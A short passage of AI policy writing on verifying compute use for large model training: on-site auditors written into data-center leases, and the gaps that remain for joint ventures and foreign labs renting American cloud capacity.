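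An on-site inspector could check things the records don't show, such as whether guards and locks work, or whether someone has connected extra machines to the cluster. The statute could require a developer to rent only from data centers that agree in the lease to admit an independent auditor. A private auditor invited by the building's owner doesn't need the same diplomatic permission as a US official. If the host country forbade private audits too, the developer would have to train a model of this size somewhere else.

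None of this helps much with the joint venture, where the foreign partner may keep the records, or with a foreign lab that rents from an American cloud. The cloud company can report how many chips the lab used and for how long, but not whether the lab ran the tests it promised in its safety case.
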